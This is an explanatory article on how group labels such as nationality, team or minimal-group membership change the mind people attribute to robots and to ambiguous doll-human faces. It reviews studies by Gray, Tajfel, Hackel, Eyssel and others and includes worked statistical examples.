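# Ingroup and outgroup effects in how people perceive robots' minds

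## Mind attribution and group membership

Mind attribution is the judgment that something has mental states, for example that it can plan, remember, want things or feel pain. People constantly make this judgment about one another, and they also make it about animals, gods and machines. Someone can believe that a robot has a mind whether or not it does. Psychologists who study mind attribution mostly ask what leads people to such beliefs rather than whether the beliefs are true.

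In social psychology, a person's ingroup is the group they count as their own, and an outgroup is any group they don't belong to. People tend to treat ingroup members better and to see more of a mind in them. Since about 2011, researchers have tested whether the same holds for robots by giving a robot a nationality, a place on a team or a skin-like colour and then asking people what it can think and feel. Such labels carry almost no information about how the robot works, so if changing only the label changes the mind people see in it, their judgment is not based on evidence about the robot.

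### Agency and experience

Psychologists long assumed that people see mind as a single quantity that varies only in amount. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested that assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* with an online survey. Respondents compared thirteen characters in 78 pairs, rating on a five-point scale which character had more of a capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The characters included a baby, a five-year-old girl, several adults, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and one robot, Kismet. Respondents saw a photo of Kismet and a short description of how it perceives social signals and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. Each survey covered one of eighteen capacities or one of six personal judgments, and 2,040 people completed a total of 2,399 surveys.

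The researchers then used principal components analysis, which reduces many correlated measures to a few underlying dimensions, to find capacities that rose and fell together across characters. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation. The first, which they named experience, is the perceived capacity to feel, and it included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, among others. The second, agency, is the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, and it included self-control, memory, planning and morality. Some capacities correlated strongly with only one dimension. Hunger correlated .97 with experience and .15 with agency, and self-control showed nearly the reverse pattern. Consciousness correlated about equally with both, at .71 with experience and .69 with agency.

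Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, report that in the 2007 data, Kismet's agency fell between that of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, while its experience was about that of the dead woman. These scores are relative, because respondents only marked which of two characters had more of a capacity. Kismet's low experience score therefore places it near the bottom of the characters compared, but does not show that people thought it felt nothing. Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions instead of two, though Ladak and colleagues note that agency and experience have held up as dimensions in work on robots.

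In their own survey, 975 Americans rated the agency and experience of fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities on absolute scales from 0 to 100. Among the AI systems, average agency ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, compared with 94 for an adult human. Average experience ranged from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, compared with 97 for the human. ChatGPT's experience score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. People therefore saw the newer systems much as they had seen Kismet, as having some agency and hardly any experience.

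The distinction matters because people attach different moral judgments to experience and agency. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated far more strongly with experience (.85) than with agency (.26). When they asked which would deserve more punishment if both had caused someone's death, the answers correlated with agency (.82) much more than with experience (.22). The study used only thirteen characters, but the difference between the two dimensions was statistically significant for both questions. This pattern suggests that people would hold a robot like Kismet partly responsible for what it does but worry little about what others do to it.

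Perceived experience and agency correspond less neatly to separate moral judgments when people assess AI systems. Ladak and colleagues found that perceived experience predicted concern for an AI's treatment more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did, which fits the older result, but the two predicted moral responsibility about equally well. Researchers who report a single "mind" score can therefore miss a change in the dimension most closely related to how people treat the robot.

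### Social identity and the minimal group

An influential explanation of hostility between groups, associated with the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, was that they compete for something real, such as wealth, power or a prize. Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether people would favour their own group when nothing like this was at stake. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested this with what psychologists now call minimal groups, which are formed arbitrarily within an experiment and have no history or interests.

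*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure, in which participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen or chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant that their answers had placed them in a particular group, though the assignment was random. Participants didn't know which group anyone else was in. Each then divided money between two others, identified only by code number and group, and could never give any to themselves.

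Suppose a boy in the Klee group has to choose one of thirteen pairs of point amounts. The first amount in each pair goes to another Klee member and the second to a Kandinsky member. The pairs start at 7 and 1, and each step adds one point for the Klee member and two for the Kandinsky member, so the middle pair is 13 and 13 and the last is 19 and 25. If he wants the most for his own group, or the most for everybody, he should choose the last pair. If he wants to be fair, he should choose the middle one. The only reason to choose 7 and 1 is that it puts his group ahead by the widest possible margin, even though his fellow member gets twelve points fewer than with the last pair.

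Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that participants' choices reliably favored the ingroup, though fairness also had some influence. Participants cared more about the ingroup getting more than the outgroup than about how much the ingroup got.

Tajfel and Turner explained this with social identity theory. Part of a person's self-image, their social identity, comes from the groups they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others, and they will create a difference in their group's favour where there was none. In the minimal group experiments, participants could compare their groups only by money.

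The theory applies only when people see the group as part of who they are, so being assigned to a group by an experimenter is not enough. Ingroup identification is how much a person cares about belonging to a group. *Egalitarian norms can deflate identity-bias link in real-life groups* (2025) describes the link between stronger identification and more favouritism as well documented, but finds that it depends on the group's own norms. Experiments on unfair offers have been less consistent. *Effects of Ingroup Identification on Ingroup Favouritism during Fairness Norm Enforcement* cites one in which the strongest identifiers were harsher on unfair members of their own group than on outsiders, and another in which loyalty to the group made no difference to bias. When an experiment with arbitrary groups finds no group effect, one possible reason is that the participants never cared about the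 group.

Critics have long suspected that participants in minimal group experiments do what they think the experimenter wants. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) supports this criticism by arguing that the design removes merit, need and reciprocity, the usual grounds for sharing things out, and leaves participants to choose based on the contrast between groups. Tajfel and Turner had answered an earlier version of the criticism with reports collected after the sessions, in which only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and not all of those acted on it. This gives their reply some support, but people can take a hint without being able to report it afterwards. The effect itself is fairly reliable. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found ingroup favouritism in all twenty countries it covered, though its strength varied.

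More recent work suggests that people may not need groups to discriminate. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) summarizes seven experiments by Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey with more than 1,400 people in Britain. Participants were not put in groups. They chose a painting, estimated the number of dots or tossed a coin, and then gave money to one other person, knowing only that person's choice or result. On average they gave 43.1% more to someone whose result matched their own, and they favoured matches even when the result came from a coin toss. Tajfel and his colleagues had already shown that people favour their own group when the experimenter openly assigns groups at random, and took this to rule out similarity as the cause. The coin toss weakens that inference, because sharing a random outcome is a kind of similarity.

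In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (2025), Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues had 500 Americans divide resources after a dot-estimation task and told some of them that the recipient was an AI. Participants favoured a recipient whose estimate agreed with theirs, and did so about equally whether it was human or artificial. The researchers had expected more discrimination against the AI. However, the study measured how people divided money, and someone can reward a machine without believing that it feels anything.

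Research on dehumanization, the denial of human traits to people or to humanlike beings, comes closer to mind attribution. Around 2000, Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues found that people credit outgroup members with fewer complex emotions, such as compassion and remorse, than members of their own group, an effect they called infrahumanization. Nick Haslam argued in 2006 that people dehumanize others in two ways. They may deny them the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as rationality, or deny them warmth and feeling and so liken them to machines. Both accounts concern how humans see other humans. Seeing outgroups as less human seems distinct from disliking them. In *Young children perceive less humanness in outgroup faces*, McLoughlin, Tipper and Over (2017) studied five- and six-year-olds. The tendency to see outgroup faces as less human grew with age, whereas even the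 youngest children preferred their own group, and the two tendencies did not correlate.

### Measuring the mind people see

Most researchers measure mind attribution by asking participants directly. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) had participants rate each player in a game on items such as whether it was capable of planned action, had goals or could experience pain. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), with 4 marked as the average human. Marking the midpoint guards against a known problem, which is that people may judge robots by the standard of robots and people by the standard of people, so that a "5" means different things for the two. However, if most people already rate a robot's capacity for pain near the bottom of the scale, an outgroup label has little room to lower it.

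Ratings also depend on what people are aware of and willing to admit. Researchers use implicit tasks to try to avoid this problem by measuring response speed instead of asking for opinions. In an implicit association test, for example, people sort words and pictures with two keys, and the researcher checks whether they are faster when robots share a key with human words than when robots share one with machine words. A faster pairing suggests a stronger association in memory, but it does not establish that people believe the robot has a mind.

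Researchers can use faces to measure how much human likeness people require before they see a mind. They blend a photograph of a doll or statue with one of a similar-looking person, producing a series of pictures that runs from wholly artificial to wholly human. The mind threshold is the point in the series at which someone is as likely as not to see a mind. A lower threshold for one group means that its faces can look less human and still be seen as having a mind. The threshold need not fall halfway along the series. When McLoughlin and colleagues asked adults to sort such pictures into dolls and humans, the most ambiguous picture in five of eight series was more than half human.

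To compare results across measures as different as these, researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

If people give an ingroup robot an average of 40 out of 100 for agency and an outgroup robot 30, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the ingroup robot's ratings are above the outgroup robot's average, so the two sets still overlap heavily. By convention, a d of around 0.2 is small, around 0.5 is medium, and 0.8 or more is large. When the same people judge both targets, researchers may instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, as McLoughlin and colleagues appear to have done for a pilot with 32 children (d = .39). The resulting values are not strictly comparable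 with those from studies in which different people judge each target. The size of d also doesn't show how certain the result is, because a sizable d can occur by chance in a small sample and a trivial d can be statistically significant in a very large one.

None of these measures can show by itself why a label had an effect. In the cleanest experiment, two sets of people watch the same robot do the same things, and only the label differs. The robot itself then cannot explain any difference in the mind they attribute to it, but what they infer from the label can. For example, people who hear that a robot was built in their own country may reasonably assume that it understands their language or was designed for people like them. An arbitrary label removes most such inferences, but participants may not care about the group it refers to.

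## Human and doll faces: how a group label changes the evidence people require

Almost everyone sees a mind in a photograph of a person and none in a photograph of a doll, so a group label can have little effect in either case. It could matter more for a face in between. Hackel, Looser and Van Bavel tested this in *Group membership alters the threshold for mind perception* (2014), using faces that were part human and part doll. They told participants that some faces belonged to their own group and others to another group, then compared how human each kind of face had to look before participants saw a mind in it.

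### Where a mind appears in a face

The method comes from *The Tipping Point of Animacy* (Looser and Wheatley, 2010). Looser and Wheatley prepared twenty series of pictures, each blending a doll's face into a human face in equal steps. Sixty students at Dartmouth College rated eleven pictures from each series, 220 in all, on a seven-point scale from definitely alive to definitely not alive.

The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, fitted an S-shaped curve to each student's answers, and defined the threshold as the point where the curve crosses 0.5. If people's impressions followed the physical mixture, the threshold would be 50% human, but it averaged 64%. The students also scrolled through each series in finer steps and chose the first picture that looked alive, which was 67% human on average.

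These ratings concerned life, so Looser and Wheatley brought some of the students back two months later to ask about minds. The 25 students whose data they used rated whether each face could make a plan, could feel pain and had a mind. All three sets of ratings correlated above .9 with the earlier ratings of life, and the thresholds did not differ significantly. Ratings of life are therefore a reasonable substitute for ratings of mind in this task. The result also means that people attribute agency and experience together as a face becomes more human, whereas they credit robots such as Kismet with some agency and hardly any experience. A single threshold therefore suits faces better than it would suit most robots.

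The two-thirds figure also depends on the pictures. When the doll in a series looked less realistic, people needed more of the human photograph before the blend looked alive. Bowling and Banissy (2017), in *Emotion expression modulates perception of animacy from faces*, cite average thresholds from 56% to 68% in earlier work. In their own experiments, people needed less of the human photograph to see life in happy faces than in neutral ones, and less in men's faces than in women's. They suggest that the difference between men's and women's faces may reflect the objectification of women, but also that women's faces may look more like dolls, with narrower jaws and lighter skin. If two groups of faces look different, it is therefore unclear whether a difference in threshold comes from their appearance or from how people regard the group. Hackel and colleagues avoided much of this problem by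 marking group membership with labels.

### Three experiments with group labels

In the first experiment, Hackel and colleagues assigned participants to minimal groups and had them rate blended faces from 1 to 7. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that outgroup faces had to be 67% human before participants saw a mind in them, while ingroup faces had to be only 63% human. Bowling and Banissy give the effect size as d = 0.3, which is fairly small. Still, participants probably didn't base the difference on anything they knew about the groups' members.

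The second experiment used real groups. *Democrats, republicans see each other as mindless* (Devitt, 2014), a New York University (NYU) press release, describes how NYU students rated faces that supposedly belonged either to fellow students or to students at Boston University. A screen with the university's name and logo appeared before each face. The participants also rated their agreement with statements about being invested in the NYU community. Only those who identified strongly with NYU required the Boston University faces to look more human.

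This fits the idea from social identity theory that a group has to matter to people before it affects their judgment. It fits slightly less well with the first experiment, in which groups that people had no prior reason to care about still produced a difference on average. Perhaps people come to care about a new group within minutes. The researchers also measured how strongly students identified with NYU rather than manipulating it, so students who identified strongly may have differed from the others in unrelated ways, such as how seriously they took the task.

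For the third experiment, Hackel and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans across the United States in May 2012, as the presidential campaign was intensifying. Before each set of faces, a screen with a party logo thanked members of the NYU Democrats or the NYU Republicans for serving as models. After rating the faces, participants rated how much of a threat one party posed to the other on a seven-point scale. Participants who identified strongly with their own party again required more humanness of the other party's faces, but those who felt threatened by the other party required less.

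Hackel and colleagues had predicted this effect of threat. They draw a comparison with soldiers on a battlefield, who have good reason to notice an enemy's mind and work out what the enemy is planning. But they didn't manipulate threat, and participants reported it only after they had rated the faces. People who readily see minds in their opponents may instead feel more threatened as a result, because an opponent who can plan is more dangerous.

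It is also unclear how complete the reversal was. The SPSP summary calls it a reversed effect, while Devitt describes a comparison between people who felt threatened and people who did not. These claims differ because a threatened Democrat might require less humanness of Republican faces than an unthreatened one does, but still require more of them than of Democratic faces.

Competition alone does not seem to make people see outsiders as more human. In *The Emergence of Belief Attribution and Dehumanization Are Associated*, Zhou and Hare (2026) ran two experiments with 247 children aged three to six, using minimal groups that were supposedly competing. In the first, children chose a green or yellow circle, put on a matching wristband and heard that their team would play against the other one. Children who understood that someone else can hold a false belief rated the other team as less human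 than their own. Those who did not yet understand this showed no such difference in their ratings, although they too liked the other team less. The result does not contradict the one from 2012, because a contest over who remembers stories best poses little threat and the children rated humanness directly instead of looking for minds in ambiguous faces. It does suggest that rivalry has to become more serious before the bias reverses.

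### The threshold as a curve

A simple equation shows what a shift of four percentage points means in practice:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − T)))

Here x is the percentage of the face that is human, T is the threshold, and P is the probability that someone sees a mind. The slope, k, sets how sharply people go from seeing no mind to seeing one. When x equals T, P is 0.5. This is the logistic curve. Looser and Wheatley fitted the cumulative normal, which has a very similar S shape, but the logistic makes the arithmetic easier.

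The thresholds in the first experiment were 63% human for the ingroup and 67% for the outgroup. The slope used here, 0.2 per percentage point, is an illustration and does not come from the data. For an ingroup face that is 65% human, k(x − T) is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 60%. For an outgroup face with the same mixture, it is −0.4, which gives about 40%.

| Human share of the face | Ingroup label | Outgroup label |
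|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 65% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

So a small shift in the threshold can produce a gap of 20 percentage points for the most ambiguous faces and almost none for faces that are clearly human or clearly dolls. The gap also depends on the slope. With k = 0.1, the probabilities at 65% human would be about 55% and 45%. The equation simplifies the experiment, because participants gave ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, so the threshold is strictly the point where their ratings crossed the middle of the scale.

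### A stricter criterion or a weaker ability

A group label could change people's answers by changing either the curve's threshold, T, or its slope, k. If T rises, people apply a stricter criterion. The whole curve moves towards the human end and keeps its shape, so people fail to recognise more humans but mistake fewer dolls for humans. If k falls, people are worse at telling dolls from humans. The curve flattens, and they see more mind in the dolls and less in the humans.

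Looser and Wheatley tested how well people tell faces apart in a separate experiment without group labels. They showed 25 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were the same. Pictures that differed were always 18 percentage points apart. The researchers scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well people detect a difference after allowing for any tendency to answer "same". People were best at noticing a change when the two faces were on either side of the threshold between the categories, where d′ was 0.78, compared with 0.43 for pairs near the human end and 0.27 for pairs near the doll end.

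A stricter criterion would produce the higher outgroup threshold that Hackel and colleagues found, but a threshold alone does not show whether the slope also changed. Related work suggests that it sometimes does. In *Real or Artificial?* (Krumhuber, Swiderska and colleagues, 2015), 66 students in India rated either South Asian or white faces, each ranging from a photograph to a version with artificial-looking skin. The average threshold for seeing a mind was about 50% human for South Asian faces and 69% for white ones. But the students rated the most artificial white faces as more capable of feeling pain than the equivalent South Asian faces, and the most human white faces as less capable. A stricter criterion would have lowered the ratings of white faces throughout, so this looks more like a flatter curve for white faces.

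Krumhuber and colleagues attribute the pattern to a wish to protect the ingroup. They suggest that people credit faces that clearly belong to their group with a full mind, but are careful not to include artificial faces. Alternatively, the students may have had less practice at reading white faces. Their thresholds for white faces also varied more from person to person, and averaging steep curves with widely spread thresholds produces a shallow curve even if each person's ability is the same for both sets of faces. The threshold comparison seems to include only 45 of the 66 students, judging by its degrees of freedom. The two sets of faces also looked different, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of group membership as well as one that varies only the group label.

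Even if a label changes only the criterion, it might do so in two ways. An ingroup face might look more alive, or it might look the same while people become more willing to say that it has a mind. Hackel and colleagues favour the first reading, describing a change in how people interpret physical features. Their ratings are compatible with both, and a participant who sees a party logo before a set of faces may well guess what the experimenters are testing. Repeating the same-or-different test with group labels would help distinguish the two readings, because if the label changes what people see, the pairs they find easiest to tell apart should shift along with the threshold.

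### Loneliness and the motive to find a mind

Other social factors besides group membership also influence the threshold. In *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy*, Powers, Worsham and colleagues (2014) used Looser and Wheatley's pictures to test whether people who want company see life more readily. In their first study, 29 students classified faces as animate or inanimate, then completed a questionnaire about their need to belong. Those with a stronger need tended to have lower thresholds (r = −.37), though the 95% confidence interval ran from −.65 almost to zero.

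In the second study, an experiment, Powers and colleagues gave students a personality test and then told them, at random, that they would have either lonely lives or lasting relationships. Among the 42 students in the final analysis, those who expected to be lonely saw life in a face once it was 66.1% human, compared with 73.2% for the others. The effect was large (d = 0.83) but imprecisely estimated, with a confidence interval for the difference of 2 to 13 percentage points. The researchers also excluded five students who never consistently saw life in the faces, which is a lot when each group has about twenty people.

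Powers and colleagues note that their shift of about 7 points is close to the 4 to 8 points that Hackel and colleagues found, and take this as a sign that social motives reliably affect the threshold. With an interval that wide, the agreement could easily be due to chance. Bowling and Banissy later tried to replicate the link with the need to belong in an online study of 104 people. In their summary, they name only one trait associated with a lower threshold, a tendency to focus on outward events rather than feelings.

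If the effects are real, one motive could account for all of them. People may lower their threshold for seeing a mind in anyone whose mind matters to them at that moment. Members of their own group are likely companions, a lonely person needs companions more urgently, and it is useful to know what a threatening opponent plans to do. On this account, neither group membership nor liking lowers the threshold by itself. But almost any result can be made to fit. If threatened partisans had required more humanness of their opponents, that would have looked like ordinary dehumanization. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure how much a target's mind matters to someone before they measure that person's threshold.

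Hackel and colleagues showed participants still pictures of ambiguous faces and asked whether each was closer to a person or to an object. Someone who meets a robot usually knows that it is a machine and can also observe its behaviour. The instructions make the comparison with robots harder still. According to Devitt, the researchers explained what they meant by a mind by telling participants that a human mind differs from that of an animal or a robot. Participants who took this literally were looking for a specifically human mind, which most people would not expect any robot to have, whatever group it belonged to.

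## The robot with a German or a Turkish name

A name and a place of manufacture are enough to give a robot a nationality. In *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), the psychologists Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt used both to test whether people see more of a mind in a robot from their own country. Jarrett reports in *Robot prejudice* (2012) that 78 German students volunteered, thinking they would help improve a prototype.

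All the students saw the same pictures of one humanoid robot. Half learned that it was called Armin, a typical German name, and came from developers in Germany. The other half learned that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. The students who saw Armin attributed more mind to the robot than those who saw Arman. They also rated it as warmer and better designed, felt psychologically closer to it and were more willing to live with it.

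Each student rated either the German robot or the Turkish one, not both, which made the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. But the sample was small. With about 39 students per version, a difference has to reach roughly d = 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a difference of exactly that size would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.9. If the true effect were 0.3, about three in four experiments of this size would find no significant difference, and the rest would overestimate the effect. The result is therefore better evidence that the label had some effect than of how large that effect was.

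### What students could infer from the label

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt concluded that people sort robots into social groups much as they sort one another. In an interview with Bartneck in *Robots and Racism* (2019), Eyssel said that the German participants had derogated the outgroup robot, as people do with human outgroups. But no students rated the robot without a nationality, so the experiment cannot show whether the Turkish label lowered ratings of the robot's mind or the German label raised them.

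It is also unclear how much of the difference was specific to mind. All five measures favoured Armin, including the rating of its design, although the pictures were identical. Perhaps the students liked the German robot better and rated it higher on everything. A study could test this by asking about capacities that don't make a household robot more appealing, such as feeling hunger or fear. If people also attributed more of these to an ingroup robot, general approval would be a less convincing explanation.

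The students may also have assumed that the German robot was better engineered. Someone who associates Germany with good machines could reasonably expect a German robot to have better software, and therefore to be better at planning and remembering. This assumption would explain higher ratings for agency better than higher ratings for experience, since good engineering gives little reason to think that a robot feels pain. Researchers cannot distinguish this explanation from group favouritism using a single mind score that combines agency and experience.

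Turks are the largest minority in Germany, so a Turkish name may also bring to mind prejudices that a Danish name would not. Jarrett regretted that the researchers had not measured the students' prejudice, and asked whether people without any would still have favoured Armin. If not, the experiment is evidence of German attitudes towards Turks and much weaker evidence of ingroup effects in general. Eyssel did measure prejudice in a later experiment with robots coloured like human skin, and told Bartneck that the team would have missed the effect without that measure.

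Some simple algebra shows why the 2012 design cannot separate group membership from the reputation of a country. Let s be the extra mind that people attribute to a German robot, compared with a Turkish one, because of what they believe about the two countries. Let g be the extra mind they attribute to any robot from their own country. The difference between the ratings of Armin and Arman is then:

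German participants: D₁ = s + g

Turkish participants: D₂ = s − g

The group effect g is half the difference between D₁ and D₂, and s is half their sum. Suppose Germans rate Armin 0.6 points higher than Arman (D₁ = 0.6). If Turkish participants also rate Armin higher, by 0.2 points (D₂ = 0.2), then s is 0.4 and g is 0.2. If they instead rate Arman 0.6 points higher (D₂ = −0.6), s is zero and the whole effect comes from group membership. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt could estimate only D₁ because all their participants were German.

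Even with both sets of participants, the calculation assumes that Germans and Turks hold the same beliefs about the two countries. If Turks think better of Turkish engineering than Germans do, the calculation counts the disagreement as ingroup favouritism. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by adding a robot from Japan, which has a strong reputation in robotics. Germans should rate the Japanese robot about as highly as a German one if they care about engineering, but lower if they favour their own group.

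### A German and an Egyptian robot at the same table

The students in the 2012 experiment judged a robot they had never met. In *Would You Like to Play with Me?* (Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André, 2014), 38 Germans played a card game with two physical robots, both of them NAOs, a small humanoid model. One was named MAIK and had a German flag sticker, and participants were told that German students had programmed its artificial intelligence. The other was named MALIK and had an Egyptian flag, and its programmers were supposedly Egyptian guest students.

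In each round, one player drew an adjective and the other two each offered a noun to go with it. The first player chose the better noun, and whoever had offered it won a point. Half of the participants had MAIK as their partner and MALIK as their opponent, and the other half had the reverse. Participants got a chance to win 50 euros if they and their partner together scored more than twice as many points as their opponent. Both robots followed a fixed script, each choosing the participant's noun four times and the other robot's three times, so differences in the robots' behavior could not explain differences in their ratings.

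After the game, participants answered nine questions about each robot's mind on a scale from 1 to 7. They judged how far it could feel hunger, joy, pain and fear, whether it could hope and be aware of things, and whether it had a personality, a will of its own and a soul. MAIK scored 2.22 on average and MALIK 2.06. Whether a robot had been the participant's partner or opponent made no detectable difference.

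This result is in the same direction as the one from 2012, but it is weak. The gap of 0.16 points is only about 15% of the standard deviation of the ratings (d = 0.15). The effect size is larger, about 0.33, when the gap is divided by how much it varied from person to person, because most participants gave the two robots similar scores. Häring and colleagues report a p-value of .05, but their test statistic, F(1, 36) = 4.04, is just short of the 4.11 needed for significance at that level. Both averages were also close to the bottom of the scale, so at most, participants were slightly less inclined to deny a mind to the German robot.

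The questions help with one doubt about the 2012 result, that a belief in superior German programming could have raised the German robot's scores. Four of them concerned experience and none asked about planning, memory or self-control, so such a belief would not obviously affect the answers. But participants saw two robots that differed only in their flags and answered the same questions about each, so they could guess what the researchers were interested in far more easily than the students in 2012 could.

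The other measures were also mixed. MAIK's lead in perceived competence, 4.84 to 4.58, was not significant (p = .08). Participants felt closer to MAIK than to MALIK when MAIK was their partner, but not when it was their opponent. Häring and colleagues also conclude that people cooperated more with the German robot. On average, participants gave a German partner 1.71 more points than its opponent, and an Egyptian partner 0.90 more. Only the German partner's lead differed significantly from one point, the smallest possible lead for a partner, but the two leads did not differ significantly from each other (t of about 1.6, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations).

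Häring and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes of Germans and Egyptians could have influenced the ratings, but they point to a similar bias in an earlier experiment where robots were assigned to arbitrary groups. That would show that a group label alone can produce a bias, though a national label could still work mainly through stereotypes.

### When every robot is foreign

If all the robots in an experiment are foreign, none gets the ingroup bonus, so any difference between them has to come from something else. Spatola, Anier and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception*, with 139 French participants (average age about 22). They told each participant that four robots had come from one of four countries: Canada, Spain, Russia or Turkey.

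The researchers chose the countries using a common model in social psychology, in which stereotypes vary mainly in warmth (such as sincerity and trustworthiness) and competence (such as ambition and confidence). In a pretest, people saw Canada as warm and competent, Spain as warm but less competent, Russia as competent but cold, and Turkey as low on both. The four robots were a headless industrial machine, a mechanical humanoid, an "iconic" humanoid with a simplified face, and a robot that closely resembled a person.

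Participants rated each robot's warmth and competence. They also rated its humanness on two scales that match Haslam's two forms of dehumanization. The "human nature" scale covers traits that set people apart from machines, and the "human uniqueness" scale covers traits that set them apart from animals. Both scales overlap with mind attribution but also include aspects of character, so they don't measure mind attribution directly.

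Participants found robots warmer when they thought the robots' country was warmer (p = .029). The effect depended heavily on the robot's shape. The table shows how ratings changed when a robot supposedly came from Canada or Spain instead of Russia or Turkey.

| Robot | Warmth | Human nature | Human uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
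| Mechanical humanoid | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Iconic humanoid | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Human-like | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |

A national label changed how human the robot seemed, at least for the mechanical humanoid, even though every country was an outgroup. This makes the effect of the Turkish label in the 2012 experiment harder to interpret, because participants in the French pretest rated Turkey low on both warmth and competence. If German students held similar stereotypes, they could have rated Arman below Armin without favouring Germany. But Spatola and colleagues did not include a French robot, so their experiment could not measure how much ingroup favouritism would have added.

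It also provides little evidence about engineering. In the main experiment, participants did not rate Canada and Russia as significantly more competent than Spain and Turkey (p = .069), even though people in the pretest had. Overall, they rated robots from the more competent countries as more competent, but the difference between the two pairs of countries was not significant for any single robot. Spatola and colleagues also report that the mechanical humanoid seemed more uniquely human when it came from a more competent country. They base this on an interaction between competence and robot shape (F(3, 133) = 2.17, p = .048), but an F of that size normally corresponds to a p of about .09.

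The effect of shape is hard to explain. Spatola and colleagues suggest that people apply human stereotypes to a robot only if it looks enough like a person, which would explain the result for the industrial machine. For the human-like robot, they suggest the uncanny valley, the idea that almost-human figures are unsettling. People may have expected a warm country to design a pleasant robot and reacted against this one when it made them uncomfortable. But the mechanical humanoid made participants about as uncomfortable, and the warm-country label still made it seem more human.

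The results also don't fit the prediction suggested by the experiments with doll faces, that labels should matter most for the most ambiguous cases. The iconic humanoid was the only robot whose humanness ratings did not differ significantly from the middle of the scale, but the label did not change those ratings. The mechanical humanoid and the industrial machine received nearly identical ratings for human nature, yet the label affected only the humanoid. With four robots and so many comparisons, some of the pattern may be due to chance.

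Spatola and colleagues also consider whether their result is just the country-of-origin effect known from marketing, in which buyers judge a product's quality by where it was made. They argue that this effect requires knowledge of a country's technology, and their participants rated their knowledge of the country's robotics at only 5 out of 100 on average. They add that the marketing effect concerns qualities such as safety and sturdiness rather than warmth. But people who say they know almost nothing about Turkish robotics can still have a hunch about it. They might also expect designers from a friendly country to build a friendly robot, an expectation that Spatola and colleagues themselves use to explain the result for the human-like robot.

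The procedure may also have strengthened the effect. To bring the stereotypes to mind, the researchers asked participants to rate how well traits of warmth and competence fitted the country, a prompt that a buyer reading a label on a box doesn't get. Participants who had just been thinking about whether Spaniards are warm may have applied that thought to a Spanish robot, or realised that the researchers expected them to.

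Even with this help, the robot's supposed country of origin mattered much less than its appearance. Shape accounted for about a third of the variation in human nature ratings that other factors in the analysis did not explain, compared with about 3% for the warmth of the country. The comparison is rough, because every participant saw all four shapes but only one country.

### Robots with an American identity

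More recent experiments have used American participants and robots that talk. *Beyond Machines and Algorithms* (Barfield, 2024) reports four experiments on whether people assign an ethnic identity to a robot and how this affects their view of it. Participants assigned one when the robot gave them cues. They anthropomorphized a robot with American cues more than one with Chinese or Mexican cues. They also classified robots that seemed to share their ethnicity as ingroup members and rated them more favourably.

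The classification matters because a label can have an effect without making anyone feel that a robot is one of their own. A German student might expect a German robot to work well and still regard it as an appliance. If participants treat the robot as an ingroup member, an explanation based on social identity theory becomes more plausible, though not certain, because people may be more willing to count a robot as one of their own when they already like it.

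Barfield returned to the subject in *Evaluating Biases for Robots Presenting with Perceived National Identities* (2026), which reports two experiments on people who identified as American. The robot's speech signalled an American or a Mexican identity in one experiment, and an American or a Chinese identity in the other. Participants showed a strong bias towards the American version, while the results for the Mexican and Chinese versions were mixed.

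The preference that Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt found among German students has therefore reappeared in another country, with different outgroups and a robot that speaks. The anthropomorphism finding in Barfield's dissertation is the closest to their result on mind. But anthropomorphism is a broader judgment, and in the 2012 experiment it included warmth as well as mind. Someone can find a robot more humanlike because it seems friendly, without believing that it feels or plans more than another robot does.

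Speech also adds a complication that the German experiments avoided. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent* treats what a robot says as a possible cue to its ethnicity, and its title names accent as another. An accent can affect how easily listeners understand a robot as well as where they think it comes from. If Americans find an American accent easier to understand, they may credit the robot with more intelligence for that reason alone. A name printed under identical pictures, as in 2012, is less lifelike but makes it easier to isolate the effect of perceived origin.

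The mixed results for the other two identities may mean that Americans do not treat all foreign robots alike, perhaps because they hold stereotypes about particular countries. Everyone in the 2026 experiments identified as American, so their preference for American robots could come from a widespread belief that American technology is better rather than from loyalty to their own group. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need Mexican and Chinese participants to rate the same robots.

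## Robots assigned to arbitrary groups

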